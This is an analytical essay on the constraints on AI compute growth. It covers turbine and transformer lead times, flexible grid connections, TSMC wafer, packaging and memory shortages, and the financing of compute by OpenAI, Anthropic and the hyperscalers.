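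Waits for power equipment from GE Vernova are getting longer. In December 2026 the company was selling production slots for 2030, 2031 and 2032, so the earliest were a little over three years away. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects at least 150 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2027, which he said would effectively sell out production through 2032. A customer arriving then would wait at least five years. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026) also reports that GE Vernova has already collected more than half the price of a contract for nearly 8 gigawatts at a SoftBank project in Ohio, although it won't ship much of the equipment until 2028 and 2029.

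Other sources of on-site power avoid the turbine queue but have drawbacks of their own:

- Gas engines come in units of roughly 10 to 20 megawatts. A gigawatt site would need at least 50, but it could start running on the first few.
- Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so they cause less of the air pollution that permits restrict. They still need a gas supply, the sticking point at Oracle's New Mexico campus.
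- Solar panels are cheap but need a lot of land and labour. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a 1-gigawatt data centre would need 4 to 7 gigawatts of panels plus batteries, covering about 20,000 acres if the panels turn to follow the sun.
- Batteries generate nothing, but they can cover short interruptions. Running a gigawatt site for four hours takes 4 gigawatt-hours of storage.
- Restarting a closed nuclear plant takes years, even though the plant already exists. When Constellation Energy agreed in September 2024 to restart a Three Mile Island reactor for Microsoft, it expected to finish in 2028. That power will travel over the grid, so it doesn't remove the need for a connection.

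Air permits also limit what developers can burn. Under the Clean Air Act, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major permit. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach this limit within a few hours, so developers use diesel only as a backup. PJM's new proposal would also restrict on-site power by letting a grid-connected site subtract at most 50 megawatts of its own generation from the demand that PJM counts, with some exemptions. A gigawatt site with a gigawatt of turbines would still count as a 950-megawatt customer.

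Power from small on-site generators often costs more than grid power, but the extra cost matters less than the delay in waiting for a grid connection. A site drawing a full gigawatt uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, so paying $50 more per megawatt-hour adds $438 million a year. Its servers and networks cost about $26 billion, or $8.7 billion a year if they lose their value over three years, as Dwarkesh Podcast assumes for chips. A year of the more expensive power therefore adds about as much cost as leaving the equipment idle for 18 days.

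### Agreeing to switch off

Grids have to be large enough for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Under a flexible connection, a site gets power sooner by agreeing to cut its use during peak hours. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a data centre that wants guaranteed power from PJM will probably have to wait for all the necessary upgrades, while one that accepts interruptions can connect before they are finished.

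PJM has proposed three services of this kind and wants them to take effect in March 2027, well before its faster study process does. Customers would have to show that they can cut their power use within five minutes of an instruction. A customer that failed to do so would lose the service for 120 days, and permanently after a second failure. The Southwest Power Pool has a similar service that lasts up to seven years while a customer waits for a permanent connection.

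A Duke University study, which Dwarkesh Podcast cites, found that data centres willing to cut their power use 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year, would free up 76 gigawatts of transmission capacity. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need in late 2027. In Dwarkesh Podcast's view, it would cover only the growth in demand from 2026 to 2028 if AI expands very quickly. The spare capacity is also spread across the country, so a developer can't use it all at one campus.

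Switching off briefly costs far less than a delay. Idling a gigawatt of equipment for 22 hours wastes about $22 million of its value, while a one-month delay costs over $700 million. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which sites cut their load heavily 1–5% of the time, and at 5% the cost rises to about $430 million a year. A site could keep running on batteries or gas during the cuts, but air permits probably rule out running on diesel for 22 hours.

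### An 18-month building with a three-year transformer wait

Suppose a developer plans a 1-gigawatt site that takes 18 months to build, starting on the day its finance closes. The transformers take three years to arrive. If everything else is ready on time and installation takes no extra time, the opening date is

months from finance to opening = the larger of 18 and (36 − months of advance ordering)

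| When the developer orders transformers | Transformers arrive | Site opens | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| When finance closes | month 36 | month 36 | transformers |
| 12 months earlier | month 24 | month 24 | transformers |
| 18 months earlier | month 18 | month 18 | both |
| 24 months earlier | month 12 | month 18 | building |

If the developer waits for finance before ordering transformers, the finished building will have no grid power for 18 months. Reserving them 18 months before finance closes avoids this delay, despite the three-year wait. Ordering even earlier doesn't help, because the building wouldn't be ready any sooner.

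Counted from the first order, the project with 18 months of advance ordering still takes three years, but its investors don't have to commit most of their money that early. Security for a place in ERCOT's first batch is $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt. Turbines cost more to reserve. Dwarkesh Podcast forecasts that the three largest makers will earn about $100 billion from 100 gigawatts of turbines, or $1 billion per gigawatt. At that price, paying half in advance for 8 gigawatts takes $4 billion, while building 8 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $300 billion. Because turbines are so scarce, a developer that changed its mind could probably find someone to take over its order.

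Advance orders matter more when a developer is planning a series of sites. Suppose its first site opens in month 18 and it wants to open a second, three times as large, two years later. If transformers take three years to arrive, it must order them for the second site in month 6, a year before it can see any results from the first. If it waits until the first site opens to order, the second opens three years after the first, or five years after if transformers take five years. The power of its largest site grows 1.7-fold a year with advance orders. If it waits for results, the growth is 1.4-fold a year when transformers take three years and 1.2-fold when they take five.

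Developers that order this early have to guess how much power they will need, and a small underestimate leads to a large shortage. According to a calculation by Dwarkesh Podcast, hyperscalers that plan for spending to grow 30% a year and then want 40% growth will be about 20 gigawatts short by 2030.

### Why suppliers expand slowly

Waits for turbines and transformers have grown because total orders exceed what factories can make. They depend little on the size of any one site, unlike the wait for new transmission lines. More factories would shorten the waits, but suppliers have good reasons to be careful about building them.

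Dwarkesh Podcast argues that at normal profit margins, a new turbine or transformer factory pays off only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Turbine makers have misjudged demand before. In the early 2000s they expanded heavily because they expected electricity use to soar, and the unused capacity almost bankrupted them when demand collapsed.

Gas turbine makers' current plans are modest compared with the growth of AI. GE Vernova aims to raise production from 20 to 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, growth of about 11% a year, while the power of the largest AI data centre has been growing 2.3-fold a year. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity from the 2024 level, but its finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said this didn't mean it was immediately seeking twice as many orders.

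Developers could pay suppliers to take the risk. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, power generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost. On a $38 billion site, that is $2.7 billion. Paying double would cost less than leaving the servers and networks idle for four months. If developers paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover the three makers' investment at its current rate for 20 years.

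AI developers may already be crowding out other turbine buyers. Christian Bruch, the head of Siemens Energy, said that so many turbines were going to data centres and the United States that many other customers had put off decisions. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy can together make about 35 gigawatts a year, so AI developers could get enough turbines for several years of growth just by taking a larger share of that output.

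Developers don't yet seem to have bid as much for gas turbines as they could afford. GE Vernova's prices for new gas contracts are 10–20% higher than at the end of 2025, a small rise for a product that is nearly sold out for years ahead. Manufacturers are rationing turbines mostly by making customers wait. A developer could probably offer much more for an earlier slot, or buy one from another customer.

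A developer that bids more gets its turbines sooner, but makes another buyer wait longer. Higher bids increase the total supply only once manufacturers expand, and Strazik says new factory machines take 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output. Paying more for turbines also doesn't speed up grid studies or transmission line permits. Money can therefore shorten the wait for equipment much more easily than the wait for the grid, which gives developers another reason to generate their own power.

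China has fewer of these problems. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its generation has been growing more than ten times as fast. It is also the largest maker of transformers, switchgear and solar panels, and its state grid company could direct new capacity to where AI companies need it. Thirty gigawatts of AI data centres would take about 2.5% of China's power, compared with 5% of America's. A shortage of advanced chips is mainly what holds Chinese developers back, and extra electricity can only partly make up for it.

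## Chip production: factory lead times and sales

A data centre with power still needs chips, and chipmakers, like turbine makers, are slow to expand production. TSMC can make an AI chip in a few months, but opening a new factory takes years.

### From wafer to server

A chip starts on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which TSMC prints many copies of a processor. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Most AI chips sold in 2025 came from TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. Smaller numbers mean newer generations of manufacturing technology. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's wafers at this level of technology.

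TSMC then joins the processors to high-bandwidth memory using an advanced packaging method called CoWoS, which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the finished chips into servers.

| Stage | Main makers | When it happens | How fast capacity can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
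| Processor wafers | TSMC | about 16 weeks before the chip ships | 2–3 years to build a factory, 1–2 more to reach full output |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | at least 8 weeks before | suppliers sold out, shortage expected through 2027 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 8 weeks before | nearly doubled in 2025 |

A chip designer with reserved capacity can therefore get more chips in about four months. Without a reservation, it has to outbid someone else or wait for new capacity.

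### Factory dates in 2026

Edelman and Ho allowed 12 to 18 months for lithography machines, about two years for a factory upgrade, and four to five years for a new leading-edge factory. The last figure, which includes time for permits, roughly matches what TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 when analysts asked about Elon Musk's plan to build his own chip factory. SemiWiki quotes him as saying that building a factory takes two to three years and raising its output takes another one to two, for a total of three to five years without a separate allowance for permits.

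TSMC's latest project looks faster. In October 2026 it decided to build another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan and start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, but TSMC may have prepared the site beforehand, and the factory won't start at full output. Adding the one to two years Wei gives for reaching full output brings the total to two to four years.

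After a chip factory's building is finished, its machines still have to be installed. TSMC's second Arizona factory had reached this stage by October 2026. Volume production there should start in the third quarter of 2027, nine months to a year later, which is slightly ahead of schedule according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026).

Upgrades can take less than Edelman and Ho's two years, at least in packaging. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. TSMC is also converting some of its 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre wafers, which adds 3-nanometre capacity without a new building but reduces 5-nanometre output.

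Lithography machines may now take longer than 12 to 18 months to obtain. ASML (2026) can make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026. In July it planned to raise this by 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual output to about 85 and then 110. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) reports that ASML can make these increases in its existing buildings. A later headline on Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* (2025) puts demand above the capacity planned for both years. A chipmaker that had not reserved machines by late 2026 could therefore wait two years or more.

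TSMC orders its machines well in advance. In July it expected no bottleneck in its expansion, but by October it described the supply of machines as tight.

Developing a new manufacturing process takes longer still. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, due in 2028, build the capacity for it and reach high output. This needn't delay AI developers, because TSMC starts work on each process years before those developers order chips that use it.

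### How far ahead TSMC will build

TSMC is working on nearly 20 factories at once. It used to have four or five under construction at a time, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Its capital expenditure was about $41 billion in 2025 and should reach $60–64 billion in 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) reports that TSMC doesn't normally expand a process that has reached its planned capacity, but is expanding its 3-nanometre process because of demand for AI.

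TSMC still doesn't build everything customers ask for. Wei said he believes each customer's forecast, but that the forecasts can't all be true when added together, so TSMC makes its own estimate of demand. It has sent staff to the United States to check how far cloud companies have got with their data centres and whether the sites will have power, because it doesn't want its chips to end up in storage. It has also promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona but hasn't fixed a schedule, which Wei said would depend on the market.

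Under the lead-time argument, growth slows most if everyone waits for results before investing more. TSMC commits to factories in stages, as Edelman and Ho expect investors to do, but it looks at whether customers are building data centres and doesn't wait to see whether the models trained in them make money. TSMC will probably build ahead as long as developers order ahead, and it can slow its later factories if they stop.

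### The tightest stage

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. As TSMC expanded its output, their share fell to 80–85%.

Memory then became the bottleneck, partly because newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. High-bandwidth memory made up about half of an AI chip's component costs at the start of 2024 and two-thirds at the end of 2025. By May 2026 all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

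Packaging seems to have tightened again since then. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and in October that demand still exceeded supply despite large increases every year. Processor wafers are also in short supply. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers and memory among the main constraints.

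Memory is probably still the tightest of the three. Few buyers offer to pay for a supplier's factory unless they have no better way to get what they need. There are also more ways to relieve a shortage of packaging. TSMC has an agreement with another chipmaker, GlobalFoundries, to help with this stage, and Wei said he would welcome a rival packaging method because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Prices are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Wei said he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 68%, but he also said that TSMC avoids sudden price rises that its customers couldn't survive.

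The memory shortage will ease, but not soon. ASML's memory business was growing 75% in mid-2026, as memory makers expanded production of both high-bandwidth and ordinary memory. Most of the machines they are buying from ASML still have to be delivered, installed and brought up to full output.

### Chip sales since 2022

Despite these shortages, sales have grown quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. In January it had published a higher figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026).

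Most of the difference arises because the January figure covers the surge of 2023 and the October figure doesn't. For example, if quarterly sales grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, they grow 37.5-fold over the three years, or 3.35-fold a year on average.

The two figures also measure different things, since the October figure is for new chips and the January one is for all available computing capacity, including chips from earlier years. After a surge in sales, this stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while because it started small. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times as large as in 2024. The table extends those two estimates to earlier and later years, assuming that sales grow 2.5-fold a year after 2025 and that nobody retires old chips.

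| Year | Compute added (stock at end of 2024 = 1) | Stock at year-end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.74 | 1.0 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 2.6-fold |

The world's stock of compute would therefore grow more slowly each year even if sales growth held steady and factories had no new problems. Someone looking only at the stock could mistake this slowdown for the effect of longer lead times.

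The January figure may also be slightly too high, because Epoch AI's data cover AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. The total for all chips in the data jumped 73% in the first quarter of 2024, but the total for Nvidia and Google chips alone grew 30%. This gap in the data doesn't explain the 2023 surge, because Nvidia's sales alone grew 5.8-fold, from about 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 450,000 a year later.

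Over a longer period, today's growth looks fairly normal and 2023 looks like the exception. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to an older Epoch AI estimate.

### Slowdowns between generations

Epoch AI finds some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, so steady growth with ordinary errors and fluctuations could have produced them.

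The record since 2024 covers only about ten quarters, and each quarter's figure is an estimate. Epoch AI calculates how many chips a company sold mostly from its revenue and guesses about prices. For Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, for example, its 90% interval runs from 15% below the central estimate to 18% above it. If growth slowed from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, sales would be only about 5% lower after one quarter than without the slowdown, and 20% lower after a year. Some errors are the same from quarter to quarter and so don't affect the estimated growth rate, but a slowdown of that size could still take more than a year to detect.

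New chip generations make it harder to see, because sales can stall before a new chip arrives and jump afterwards. Nvidia's sales in the January data show how large this effect can be:

| Half-year | Nvidia's quarterly sales at start (H100-equivalents) | At end | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 to Q4 2022 | 71,000 | 77,000 | 1.2-fold |
| Q4 2022 to Q2 2023 | 77,000 | 212,000 | 7.5-fold |
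| Q2 to Q4 2023 | 212,000 | 450,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Q4 2023 to Q2 2024 | 450,000 | 682,000 | 2.3-fold |

At the end of 2022, the H100 was just starting to replace the A100, and ChatGPT had just come out. Sales then nearly tripled in six months, though before that rise someone could have concluded from these figures that growth in compute was nearly over.

In the fourth quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 110,000 fewer H100s and H200s than in the third, but it also sold about 200,000 B200s, each with more than twice the H100's computing power. Epoch AI's estimates are least reliable in quarters like this one, because it has to guess how much of a company's revenue came from the old chip and how much from the new one.

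Something similar may be happening in 2026. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter. If growth picks up once Rubin sales appear, the apparent slowdown was a lull; otherwise, the case for a real slowdown will be much stronger.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth a year, which can't last. Since the end of 2024, when the figure was about 283,000 H100-equivalents, growth has averaged roughly threefold a year, which is still faster than the market as a whole.

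Broadcom's quarterly revenue from AI chips more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI just locked in Broadcom's Q3 earnings through 2028* (2026). Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that the company expected $21.7 billion in the following quarter. These figures include networking chips and processors for customers other than Google, so they don't measure Google's growth alone.

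### More wafers and better chips

Computing power grows partly because companies spend more and partly because each dollar buys more. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%), faster than the longer-run rate of about 30%. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending grows about 1.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, improved performance per dollar accounts for a little over 40% of the growth in computing power.

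These gains also come with new generations of chips. Epoch AI reports that value for money hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Chipmakers still need more factories as chips improve, because part of the improvement comes from making the chips larger. A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure. TSMC already makes AI packages with five times that area and is working on versions with nine and 14 times that area. A larger package can do more computing, but it also uses more wafer area, more packaging capacity and usually more memory.

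Training compute has also grown because developers use shorter numbers. They have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. A developer that still trains with 8-bit numbers could double its compute once more by switching to 4-bit, which equals about nine months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. The switch wouldn't change the sales figures, because an H100-equivalent always counts 8-bit operations.

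Counting operations can also understate progress. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when running a finished model. The operation count is probably the better guide for training, though chips that spend less time waiting for data would raise utilisation there too.

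### Taking wafers from phones

The remaining way to make more AI chips is to use a larger share of existing wafer production. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers for AI chips in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. AI companies can afford to outbid many of those buyers, so they can get more wafers without waiting for new factories to be built.

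But AI's share of the wafers can't exceed 100%. Raising it from 12% to 100% would increase AI's supply 8.3-fold (100 ÷ 12), equal to 2.3 years of growth at the current rate (log 8.3 ÷ log 2.5). Raising it to 60% would increase supply fivefold, equal to less than two years of growth. The actual room for growth is smaller, because AI data centres also need ordinary processors and networking chips made with the same processes. TSMC expects AI agents to increase demand for ordinary processors.

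AI companies have used up most of this one-time gain in packaging and memory. The four designers took more than 90% of both in 2025. Even with the lower figure of 80–85% for packaging, taking the rest would add at most three months of growth. American designers have also absorbed much of the high-bandwidth memory that China used to buy. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there, worth about $1.4 billion, before new US export controls closed most of that market. Memory makers could still switch some production from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, but this would make phones, cars and games consoles more expensive, as AI demand already did in 2025.

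A rough projection shows how long AI's rising share of wafers could support growth. Suppose that world output of leading-edge wafers grows 30% a year, the same rate as ASML's planned production of EUV machines, and that the computing power from each wafer grows 1.4-fold a year. To keep its total computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, AI would need 1.79 times as many wafers every year (2.5 ÷ 1.4).

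| Year | Leading-edge wafers made (2025 = 100) | Wafers AI needs | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 2026 | 130 | 21 | 16% |
| 2027 | 169 | 38 | 23% |
| 2028 | 220 | 68 | 31% |
| 2029 | 286 | 122 | 43% |
| 2030 | 371 | 218 | 59% |
| 2031 | 483 | 389 | 81% |
| 2032 | 627 | 695 | 111% |

On these assumptions, processor wafers don't force a slowdown this decade. If other buyers keep 40% of the supply, AI's share stops rising in about 2030, and growth in computing power falls from 2.5-fold a year to 1.8-fold (1.3 × 1.4). AI has no similar room to take a larger share of packaging and memory, so to sustain 2.5-fold growth, their makers would have to expand output for AI about 1.8-fold every year from now on. TSMC slightly exceeded that rate in packaging in 2025, and customers were still complaining of shortages in 2026.

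TSMC's own forecast implies similar growth. The company expects its revenue from AI chips to grow 55% to 60% a year from 2024 to 2029, and says the true figure will probably be higher. If the chips' value for money also keeps improving by 49% a year, computing power would grow about 2.3-fold annually. This is only a rough check, because the prices TSMC charges chip designers and the prices they charge their customers can change at different rates.

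To keep up 2.5-fold growth after 2030, chipmakers would have to increase their total wafer output by nearly 80% a year instead of 30%. If a factory takes three to five years, as Wei says, they would need to start the plants for 2031 between 2026 and 2028. TSMC's capital expenditure is growing about 50% in 2026. The consensus forecast for 2027 is $75 billion and the bank UBS forecasts $90 billion, so growth would slow to roughly 20–45%. Part of that money will go on higher prices for machines, materials and labour rather than extra capacity.

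## The leading developers' compute spending and who finances it

Chipmakers, builders and power companies expand when someone pays them to. The lead-time argument depends on investors holding back until they have seen results from the last increase in compute. Developers' accounts and the financing deals of 2025 and 2026 provide evidence of whether they do.

### Spending since September 2025

Anthropic's compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The table adds yearly totals from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which relies mostly on press reports. For 2026, it uses the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified the company would spend, and assumes that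 Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

| Year | OpenAI | Growth | Anthropic | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not given | | $0.4 billion | |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | | $2.5 billion | 5.8-fold |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | 2.4-fold | $6.8 billion | 2.7-fold |
| 2026 | $50 billion (planned) | 3.1-fold | $29 billion | 4.2-fold |

Epoch AI's lead-time argument used a baseline in which OpenAI's compute spending grows 2.2-fold a year, reaching $36 billion in 2026. An extra year of lead time would lower growth to 1.8-fold and spending to $29 billion. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion, well above both figures, so growth would speed up in the year when the argument implies it should start to slow.

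One year is a weak test of a forecast that runs to 2035. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It therefore ordered much of the capacity it used in 2026 before Edelman and Ho published their argument. If longer lead times have held back orders since then, the effect would appear in 2027 or later.

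Higher prices also account for some of the growth in spending. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If OpenAI had paid 30% more for everything, its threefold increase in spending would have bought only 2.4 times as many chip-hours. The real effect is probably much smaller, because OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts.

Power figures avoid this problem. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Reaching 10 gigawatts by the end of that year would require capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, and reaching 12 would require 2.5-fold. If computing per watt keeps improving as it did in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's computing stock would grow about 3.3-fold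 a year in the 12-gigawatt case, compared with fourfold before.

So OpenAI's own plan includes a mild slowdown, but growth would still be well above the 2.2-fold baseline. At $38 billion per gigawatt, ten more gigawatts would cost about $380 billion, most of which OpenAI's cloud suppliers have to raise.

### A growing share of the world's chips

The computing power of new AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Developers can keep expanding their compute faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

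The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were running. Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents. If a chip takes three months to install, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million. Epoch AI's estimates for the three developers add up to about 3.6 million, which is 22% of 16 million or 30% of 12 million. Google and Meta owned another third of the world's compute, but their AI laboratories probably used only about half of it. The rest was used for recommending posts and advertisements or for serving cloud customers.

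A developer can also get chips from a rival. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal increased Anthropic's supply of chips without anyone making more, but the three developers' combined share stayed the same.

That share can't pass 100%. The time it takes to get there is

years = log(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ log(developers' growth ÷ world's growth)

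Starting from 25%, with the developers growing fourfold a year and the world 2.5-fold, this gives log 4 ÷ log 1.6, or about three years. The three developers would have all the world's AI compute by the end of 2028, so their growth has to fall to the world's rate before then. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Starting share | Developers' growth a year | World's growth a year | Years to a 60% share | Years to 100% |
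|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 25% | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.2 | 5.0 |

The world's stock tripled in 2025 and its growth should fall towards 2.5-fold a year, so the actual figure is probably between the first and fourth rows. The last row applies OpenAI's planned growth to all three developers. I included the 60% column because Google, Meta and thousands of smaller users won't give up all their chips. I expect the limit to start slowing the three developers between late 2027 and 2029.

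After that, one developer could still grow its compute fourfold a year by taking chips from the others, but the leading developers as a group could do so only if the whole industry's compute grew as fast. Chips' performance per dollar improves about 1.49-fold a year, so fourfold growth would require industry spending to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, roughly 6% of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. On that view, without the speed-up, compute growth would slow even if lead times stayed the same.

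### Hyperscalers now spend more than they take in

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle pay for much of the compute that developers rent. Until recently they could pay for it from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026.

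Five Big Tech companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter and took in $199 billion, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) gives totals of $556.9 billion spent and $542.9 billion taken in for the first nine months of the year. Together, these figures imply that the companies had a surplus of about $17 billion in the first half.

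The next table compares Epoch AI's projection for each company with that company's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure). The cash flow figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

| Company | When spending was due to pass cash flow | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already had | negative |
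| Amazon | about mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow turned negative early. Alphabet had paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and was building up a stock of its own AI chips to sell, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Its free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine.

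A company can make a profit while its free cash flow is negative, because it pays for a data centre up front but spreads the cost over many years when calculating profit. It still has to find the cash. The five companies cut their share buybacks by 83% in the first nine months of 2026, and Alphabet and Meta stopped theirs. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, and Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and about $12.4 billion by selling shares. By mid-October, AI-related dollar bond sales had reached about $419 billion, around 90% more than in all of 2025.

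Analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and then $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the computing power bought would grow about 2.1-fold in 2027 and about 1.5-fold a year after that. This would be a sharper slowdown than a plain reading of Edelman and Ho's rule implies, which is 1.8-fold growth in spending.

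I would give the later years of this forecast little weight, because even the companies' own plans for the current year have been too low. At the start of 2026, four of them planned to spend about $640 billion that year. By October they planned to spend $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to increase its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

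Borrowing can probably cover the gap between the five companies' spending and their operating cash flow for a while. If that cash flow keeps growing 29% a year, it will be around $930 billion in 2027. Spending of $1.1 trillion would then leave them about $170 billion short, less than half of what bond investors lent for AI in the first nine and a half months of 2026. The credit-rating company S&P Global Ratings expects hyperscalers' free cash flow to stay negative through 2027 and recover by 2029.

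### Lending against Anthropic's future revenue

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, and investors arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

The data centre loans make up about $15 billion of this. The other $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, someone else can take over the lease, or the chips can be sold. Google's chip partner Broadcom then covers any remaining losses on most of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

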